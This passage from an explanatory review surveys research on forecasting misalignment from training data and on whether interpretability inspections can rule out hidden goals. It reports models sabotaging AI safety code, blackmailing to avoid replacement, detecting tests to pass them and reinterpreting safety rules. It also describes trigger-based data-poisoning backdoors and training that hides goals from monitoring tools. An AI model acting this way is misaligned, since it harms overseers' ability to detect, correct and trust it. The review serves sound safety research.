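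Extrapolating from test queries is much more practical for a developer who wants to know how a model will behave at scale than estimating from activations, which researchers have mostly tried on tiny models. However, it assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when they don't. If a hidden objective affects a model's behaviour only after some signal, and no test query contains anything like that signal, there may be no trend to extrapolate. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the risk over a distribution broad enough to include any possible input, but nobody has shown that their methods work on a large model with such a distribution.

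### Testing a theory by training on it

Researchers can also use a theory of how a model works to predict the effects of training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, holds that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might later say. If so, training that changes what a model would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation, even if the model never says those things.

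In July 2026, the researchers tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it mid-task and asked it to reflect, but they didn't train its behaviour in the task itself. The model then behaved measurably better when it worked without interruption. After this training, the J-lens showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" in those situations, and removing the corresponding representations largely undid the improvement.

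This prediction is impressive because it is specific and few people would have made it without the theory. The removal experiment adds support by linking the improvement to the representations that the theory identifies. But training on ethical statements might improve a model's behaviour simply by making ethical ideas more prominent everywhere, and removing those ideas would then undo the improvement too. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train another copy of the model on the same statements in unrelated conversations and see whether it improves as much.

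The prediction also gave only the direction of the change in behaviour. A theory that predicted how much the behaviour would improve, and in which situations it wouldn't, would be easier to prove wrong and more useful to a developer.

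## Forecasting behaviour from the training procedure

A developer has the training data before having a model to inspect. If the developer could forecast the model's behaviour from the data and the training procedure, they could change these in advance instead of auditing a misaligned model afterwards. Such forecasts are difficult because fine-tuning can change behaviour the data don't cover.

### Results that researchers didn't expect

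Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The team found this effect, emergent misalignment, by accident. Before publishing, they showed a long list of possible results that included the real ones to other researchers, who rated the real ones highly surprising.

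*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear with secure code or with insecure code framed as educational. The second control is more informative because its code is also insecure, but the apparent reason for writing it is different.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on correct advice about those subjects didn't produce it. A GPT-4o trained on bad car advice told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect, although a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer.

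Other models are less susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and found that it was more severe in larger ones. The models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

Fine-tuning on data that isn't malicious can also produce answers that count as misaligned. In a common version of the test, a judge model scores each answer's coherence and alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if its coherence is above 50 and its alignment is below 30. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on odd aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, close to the 4.0% another group found with deliberately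 flawed code. Either training on harmless but odd data can cause some misalignment, or the test counts merely odd answers as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with the same rate on the eight usual questions can misbehave in different ways, so a correct forecast of the rate isn't enough to predict how a model will misbehave.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues passed a trait from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on those lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect required the teacher and student to start from the same model.

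It can also depend on technical settings that nobody would expect to matter. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation, mattered even more. A student fine-tuned under a prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves 98% of the time under that prompt, but less than 1% of the time under one that called it Qwen.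 OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies to the original GPT results.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model, described earlier, learned to cheat on Anthropic's real coding tasks. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though it still learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw a milder version in a cheating model that scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

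In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

### When clean data make things worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported that diluting bad training data with ordinary data can strengthen the bad data's effect. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when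 a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

More training doesn't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave no German, and 20 times as many lists from the German-speaking teacher gave at most 4%. The team found similar effects in three other settings:

| What the poisoned examples contain | What the team measured when the trigger was present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
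|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answers in a nineteenth-century style | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on simple tasks | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits mislabelled as 7 | Other digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

(In the cheating experiment the total number of examples stayed at 970, so clean examples replaced poisoned ones.)

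Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. Suppose the model learns how far a trait depends on the task and how far on the trigger, such as the name Michael:

trait = w(task) × task + w(trigger) × trigger

In every poisoned example, the task, the trigger and the trait are all 1, so any values of w(task) and w(trigger) that add up to 1 fit the data. The researchers argue that training tends to put the weight on the task. Ordinary questions don't involve the task, so the trait hardly shows in the answers. Adding clean examples, where the task is 1 but the trigger and the trait are 0, forces w(task) to 0 and leaves w(trigger) at 1, so the trigger name alone brings out the trait.

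Vetting training data one file at a time can miss a backdoor. If someone trained a model on only the 5,000 lists and checked its output for German, they would find none, but the lists would still create a backdoor in the full training run.

### Measuring a trait before training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, introduced a way to compute a persona vector for a chosen character trait:

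1. Choose a trait, such as sycophancy, and write one set of system prompts that encourages it and another that discourages it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets, and keep the answers that show or lack the trait as intended.
3. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each kind of answer, and subtract:

   v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

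To forecast what a dataset will do, they compare each training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x:

projection difference = average of [ h(x, y) − h(x, y′) ] · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the average activation over the answer. If the training answers average 3.0 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 2.2, the difference is 0.8, so training on the data should make the model more sycophantic. The comparison matters because a dataset of flattering replies won't change a model that already flatters everyone.

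The headline correlations, 0.76 to 0.97, relate how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a vector to how strongly the model then showed the trait. An auditor can measure that movement only after training, so it can't be used to forecast the trait from the data. The projection difference can be calculated before training, and it also correlated strongly with the trait afterwards. In real chat data, it identified troublesome examples that a language model judge had missed. But someone has to think of the trait first. For example, few people would have prepared a vector for nineteenth-century behaviour before training a model on bird names.

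Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the relevant directions without choosing a trait in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on the test prompts, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were related to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

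Wang and colleagues think pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give such advice. These characters also do other bad things, so the model becomes broadly misaligned. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that a network selects characters to play. The researchers found this explanation afterwards, but it led to an early warning. When 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

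A developer would still have to fine-tune the model to get that warning, and the researchers had picked the feature using models they already knew were misaligned. They partly addressed the second problem by ranking features only by how much their activity changed on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were in the top 100. Someone reading that list might have guessed that the model would become misaligned, but nobody has tested this approach on a problem that wasn't already known.

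### Which prompts will go wrong?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average:

distance = 1 − cos(test prompt's activation, average training activation)

After fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to prompts that had been closer to the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that hadn't been fine-tuned on the bad data showed almost no such pattern.

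That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. It uses the best layer in each case, which a forecaster would have to choose in advance. It also relies on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide much of the noise in individual answers. The researchers also kept only test prompts that another model could answer in an evil way. Still, the pattern held across many layers, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

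Format seems to explain some of the pattern. Bad medical advice is closer to ordinary chat than insecure code is. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. A forecaster who described both versions only as "bad medical advice" would make the same prediction for each.

The team also found that the direction behind misalignment can differ between models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. When a prompt told the original models to be evil, their answers were about equally evil on questions close to the training data and far from it.

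This is good evidence against a single evil persona that appears on every prompt. It is weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' account, because fine-tuning could strengthen a character that appears mainly on prompts resembling the training data. Forecasters may be able to combine the two approaches, using persona features to predict what kind of misbehaviour to expect and distance to predict where.

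### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Data attribution starts from a model's behaviour and looks for the training examples responsible. Influence functions, a classic method, estimate how an output f would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on the example, which measures how changes in the weights affect that loss. ∇f measures how they affect the output. H describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights, and its inverse is used to convert the loss gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The estimate assumes a small change. For example, suppose a model is trained only to learn the average of 1, 2 and 9, which is 4. The formula predicts that adding a second 9 would raise the answer to 5.67, but the true new average is 5.25. For a large language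 model, H is far too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it as well.

An example's influence also depends on the rest of the dataset. In the German experiment, an estimate based only on the poisoned lists would give little indication of their effect once the clean lists are added.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced features instead of outputs. In four open models, they found features that fine-tuning on bad data had strengthened. Steering aligned models with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining dataset for text connected with those features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This makes the persona account more plausible, but it doesn't show that a model would have stayed harmless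 without the stories. Removing them and retraining the model would test this directly, but would be expensive.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, ask what a reward signal has been teaching a model. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward scores and copies of the model saved at several points in training, known as checkpoints. It builds up a short list of objectives in plain English:

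1. Find prompts where the current list does worst at predicting the reward.
2. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ask it to propose new objectives.
3. Pick the proposal that most improves the prediction.
4. Keep it only if judge models can score answers reliably from its description, and if its scores follow a smooth trend during training.
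5. Repeat until the list is long enough.

In the simplest case, the result is a weighted sum:

reward ≈ w₁ × objective₁ + w₂ × objective₂ + … + wₖ × objectiveₖ

For example, a reward for writing summaries might consist mostly of conciseness plus a little accuracy. For popular open reward models, the lists captured over 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one case study of safety training, the method showed that the reward also encouraged the model to discuss illegal acts more freely, which other methods rarely detected.

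This is useful, and a developer could learn it before training finishes. But Obj-Disco describes what the reward favours, which may differ from what the model learns. In CoinRun, for example, a perfect description of the reward would have included only the coin, but the agent learned to go right.

### A forecast with a score

Most of these studies explain behaviour after the fact or report correlations. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasting directly, with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a failure such as deception or sycophancy significantly more common. The increase counts only if it also exceeds the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

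Leading language models forecast poorly when simply prompted for a probability, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The team's own forecaster has one AI agent look through the dataset and write a report on anything corrupting in it. Another model scores how coherently the data would teach each kind of failure. A logistic regression then turns four numbers into a probability:

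- how often this failure followed fine-tuning in past cases
- the data's score for this failure
- the data's highest score for any failure
- how often the model already chose the bad answer before training

The researchers fitted the regression on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. The regression had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so forecasting 22% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.17. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well (AUROC 0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate (Brier score 0.206).

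The regression relies almost entirely on a dataset's highest score for any failure. So the best predictor of whether a dataset will make a model deceptive is how strongly it teaches bad behaviour of any kind, as you'd expect from emergent misalignment.

This is a real forecast, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. However, the outcomes were measured with multiple-choice questions, and each dataset had only about 1,000 examples. The questions would miss a backdoor triggered by the name Michael unless one of them happened to include that name. The researchers also used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from real chat data. In most cases the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in simulated conversations was too small to be sure of. Chen and colleagues say forecasts need more work before anyone relies on them to choose training data.

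### What a reward leaves undecided

Forecasting a failure rate is easier than forecasting a motive, because reward-seeking, a distant goal and a collection of narrow habits can all earn the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* loosely compares training to Bayesian inference:

P(motive | training) ∝ P(motive) × how well the motive's behaviour scores

If all three motives score equally well, training doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose habits start out six times as likely as a distant goal, and reward-seeking three times as likely. After training, the odds are still 6 to 3 to 1. The forecast then depends entirely on the starting odds, which nobody knows how to measure.

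The essay lists considerations that might affect those odds. Pretraining makes some motives more natural than others. A single general motive might take fewer parameters to store than hundreds of habits. Many distant goals are possible, and all of them favour playing along in training, which would make such goals more likely. But a model with a distant goal needs more reasoning steps to choose its next line of code than a model that just wants the reward. A commenter on the essay objects that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn, and that seems right. Training also may not find the best-scoring behaviour, since a model can't learn to cheat in a way it never tries.

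Developers can try to separate the motives with what the essay calls an honest test, in which they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model should accept, while a model trying to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it. Repeatedly rejecting models that fail such tests will remove reward-seekers, but it may also favour models that have distant goals and understand what the test is for.

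*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the argument leaves out reflection (an AI's reasoning about what it wants), which might be the dominant influence on the AI's motives. The argument is most useful as a warning against inferring a motive from a reward function. It doesn't make a forecast that an experiment could test.

### Teaching the reasons

If examples of good behaviour fit several motives, a developer could try telling the model which one is meant. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained such preferences by a belief that things should be affordable, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for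 American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

The researchers made this prediction in advance, since they chose each value before training and tested it in areas the cheese data didn't cover. They then tried the method on scenarios in which an AI agent learns that its company may replace it and can prevent this by causing harm. Training on documents about the intended principles, then on examples of good conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, only reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough of those examples, the second model did as well without the documents as with them.

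Explanations also changed how models used their rules. One model that had learned rules without explanations reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons for each rule reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length instead reduced it to 12%.

Anthropic reports similar findings for Claude in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to do something unethical, in situations much like those in the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset reduced misbehaviour just as much, even though in it the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

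In another experiment, training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The gains from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The advice result is the most relevant to forecasting because its training data look so unlike the test. Training on scenarios like those in the test makes the test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported which ones worked, so this is better evidence that explanations help than that the size of the effect could have been predicted. They also say they don't fully understand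 why the documents work.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point where this kind of training fails. Their models chose ships for trading voyages. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of ethical rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the models followed the motive from their documents in 90% and 92% of cases, much as in the cheese experiment.

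The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive. The charter model went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%, and the profit model went from choosing profit 92% of the time to 46%. Real training data surely contain at least a few examples that reward the wrong thing, so a forecast based on the documents alone would often be badly wrong.

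The documents also had less effect on rules that the later examples never demonstrated. One model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't been trained on documents about the charter. For another model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further in a third model. Without written reasoning, training on the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a similar weakness in models pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs. They behaved better at first, but narrow fine-tuning on bad advice still made them misaligned.

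These tasks are artificial, and Baines and colleagues accept that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. Even so, one of their findings suggests that talking to the model may be a poor way to check the result of training. After the 2% of conflicting examples, the charter model retained its knowledge of the rules, and its answers in conversation endorsed them about as often as before. The version trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word while narrowing down the ships, and then picked the most profitable one.

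## Whether a clean inspection can show that no hidden goal exists

Suppose a developer inspects a new model before release, reads its activations on thousands of prompts, and finds no sign of a hidden goal. To conclude that the model doesn't have one, the developer must assume four things:

1. If the model had a hidden goal, its network would represent the goal somewhere.
2. The developer's tools could read that representation.
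3. The goal would be active at the layers and on the prompts the developer examined.
4. Someone looking at the tools' output would recognise the goal.

If any of these is false, a model with a hidden goal can pass the inspection.

### Would the network represent the goal?

A network can behave as if it has a preference without storing one. For example, the Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but its path channels don't represent length. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues more generally that an agent's behaviour depends on a long series of interactions with its environment, and that there may be no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it in that exact environment. If so, an inspector could read every activation correctly and still not know what the model will end up pursuing.

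The best reply is that the most worrying goals take a lot of computation to pursue. A model that hides a goal and acts on it in unfamiliar tasks has to work out which actions serve the goal and when someone might notice. It's hard to see how a network could do this without representing something about the goal.

That seems right for a model that schemes, but not for one whose harmful behaviour comes from a collection of habits. Such a model could still do a lot of damage after an inspector correctly reported that it had no hidden goal. In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing anything except their assigned tasks.

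### Could the tools read it?

Every tool described so far misses something. Sparse autoencoders discard information, the J-lens finds only concepts that have their own token, and activation oracles can learn not to report a concept.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire gave the most optimistic answer in October 2026, when he argued that researchers can study neurons directly. Many had given up on neurons because of superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that Cammarata and others misread the evidence for this theory. The most famous example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that the two share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

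When Cammarata first studied that image model, he found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After he improved the architecture but kept the model's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. He calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

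Two more detailed studies followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

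According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone could label nearly every neuron without knowing how the neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts. A goal that affects thousands of tasks may be spread across at least as many neurons.

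Unexplained neurons matter more when looking for a hidden goal than when forming a general picture of the network. In a model with a million neurons, leaving 3% unexplained would mean 30,000 unexplained neurons. Labels can also be misleading. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that makes Llama 3.1 8B more likely to output "John", whether the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

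### Would the goal be active during the inspection?

The NLA that revealed the chocolate model's motive worked at one layer and failed at a later one. An investigator with enough computing power can deal with this by reading more layers. Prompts are a harder problem because nobody can try them all, and a model may act differently when it detects a test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of being tested, its misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%.

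So a white-box method can partly correct a misleading clean result. But the researchers knew what to steer away from because they already knew that test awareness was a likely problem. They couldn't have done the same for a goal that becomes active only after a signal nobody has thought of.

A developer could also monitor activations while the model is in use, when such a signal might eventually appear. The tools would then have to work on inputs unlike the ones their builders used. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports that, in a small pilot with Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe did no better than chance on unfamiliar inputs, while predictions based on the model's behaviour remained good.

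### Would anyone recognise it?

The AuditBench results suggest that evidence which looks decisive to someone who knows the answer may not help an investigator who doesn't. Even an investigator who recognises a goal may be unable to convince anyone else. A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) doubts that people could persuade others, without behavioural evidence, that they had caught a deceptive AI. A company keen to release a model might explain away an ambiguous reading and record the inspection as clean.

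In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda considers a model that puts a serious security hole in monitoring code. The model may just be confused, and he thinks people won't respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. He thinks interpretability researchers can solve this problem. But an inspector with only a faint internal signal has no such incident to investigate.

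Giving investigators less to search may help. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and their methods helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison wouldn't work for a goal the model already had before fine-tuning.

### How much a null result is worth

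An inspection catches a hidden goal only if all four assumptions hold, so the detection rate can be low even when each assumption is fairly likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the network represents the goal, a 60% chance that the tools can then read it, a 50% chance that the developer examines the right layers and prompts, and a 55% chance that someone recognises the result. The inspection would catch about 15% of hidden goals (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.55). These figures are invented, but agents with an NLA found the chocolate model's motive in a similar share of runs.

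Let p be the probability of a hidden goal before the inspection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(goal | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

Suppose that p is 10%, d is 15% and f is 3%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the inspection misses 85 of them. It correctly passes 873 of the other 900. Of the 958 models that pass, 85 have a hidden goal, so a clean inspection lowers the developer's estimate only from 10% to 8.9%.

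This table shows how the result changes with the detection rate if the other two numbers stay the same:

| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean inspection | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8.9% | 36% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 69% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 77% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 79% |

An alarm from even the weakest tool in the table raises the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 36%. A developer can therefore have good reason to use a tool that misses most hidden goals, as long as nobody treats a clean result as reassuring.

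It would be very hard to show that a tool detects at least 99% of hidden goals. To be 95% confident of this, a developer would have to test the tool on about 300 models with known hidden goals and find that it missed none. AuditBench has only 56 models, all with planted behaviours.

Repeating the inspection helps only if the misses are independent. Ten independent clean inspections with the weakest tool would reduce the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 2.9%. But if half of all hidden goals take a form that no available tool can read, the probability can't fall below about 5.3%, however many times the developer looks. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would have a hidden goal. Even if the tools caught every goal they could read and never raised a false alarm, 50 of the 950 models that passed would still have one.

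### Training against the tool

A tool's detection rate may also fall after someone has measured it. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever the tool reports a bad sign, or keeps retraining the model until the tool reports none. The training might remove the goal, or it might change the goal's representation so that the tool can't detect it, and the inspection would come out clean either way. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 15%, the chance of a hidden goal after a clean result would be 8.9% instead of 1.1%, and the developer couldn't tell from the readings that the rate had fallen.

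Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly worry, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that people's ability to monitor a model's written reasoning may be fragile, and they recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. A developer could keep some white-box tools out of training and use them only for a final check. But if the model fails and the developer retrains it until it passes, those tools have become part of the training too.

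### What researchers expect from interpretability

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He wrote that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically, whereas now they can only discover each one by trying it. He also set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He presumably wanted much more than a bare majority, because in the example above, a tool that caught 60% of hidden goals would still leave a 4.4% chance of one after a clean inspection.

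Nanda replied the following month. He used to agree that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceptive AI could imitate good behaviour perfectly. He now expects no current line of research, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe. He still thinks interpretability is worth investing in, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he recommends combining methods that each add some confidence.

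The calculation supports Nanda's position, though a clean white-box inspection may add just a little confidence. If a behavioural audit catches half of hidden goals, with the same 10% prior and 3% false-alarm rate, a clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden goal to 5.4%. A clean white-box inspection with a 15% detection rate then lowers it to 4.8%, if the two methods fail independently.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are much more critical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its components and how they interact, have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. That now looks too harsh a judgment of white-box methods in general. For example, Anthropic's NLA helped researchers find the faulty training examples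 that probably made Claude Opus 4.6 switch languages. But an NLA describes whole activations and doesn't explain the mechanism, so its success is only weak evidence for the approach they criticise.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that this goal still seemed far out of reach, although they can't rule it out. They also regret spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores without learning whether the tools were useful. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal. In a talk, Nanda said that trying to understand a model fully, so as to be certain it isn't deceptive, is too narrow an aim.

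A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their discoveries would be useful, and that researchers who demand practical uses may miss the most important discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparing interpretability with black-box methods favours work that outperforms those methods on a test over work that produces understanding. The critics have a point if the aim is to rule out hidden goals, since a 99% detection rate may well require much deeper understanding than anyone has now. But nobody has shown that researchers can reach such understanding in time to matter, and DeepMind's approach can produce useful tools in the meantime.

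Cammarata's essay has made some people more hopeful about the ambitious approach. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main priorities are monitoring misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

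One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) independently reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Lindsey also cites the recent cybersecurity incidents, where investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the need to anticipate how training will affect alignment.

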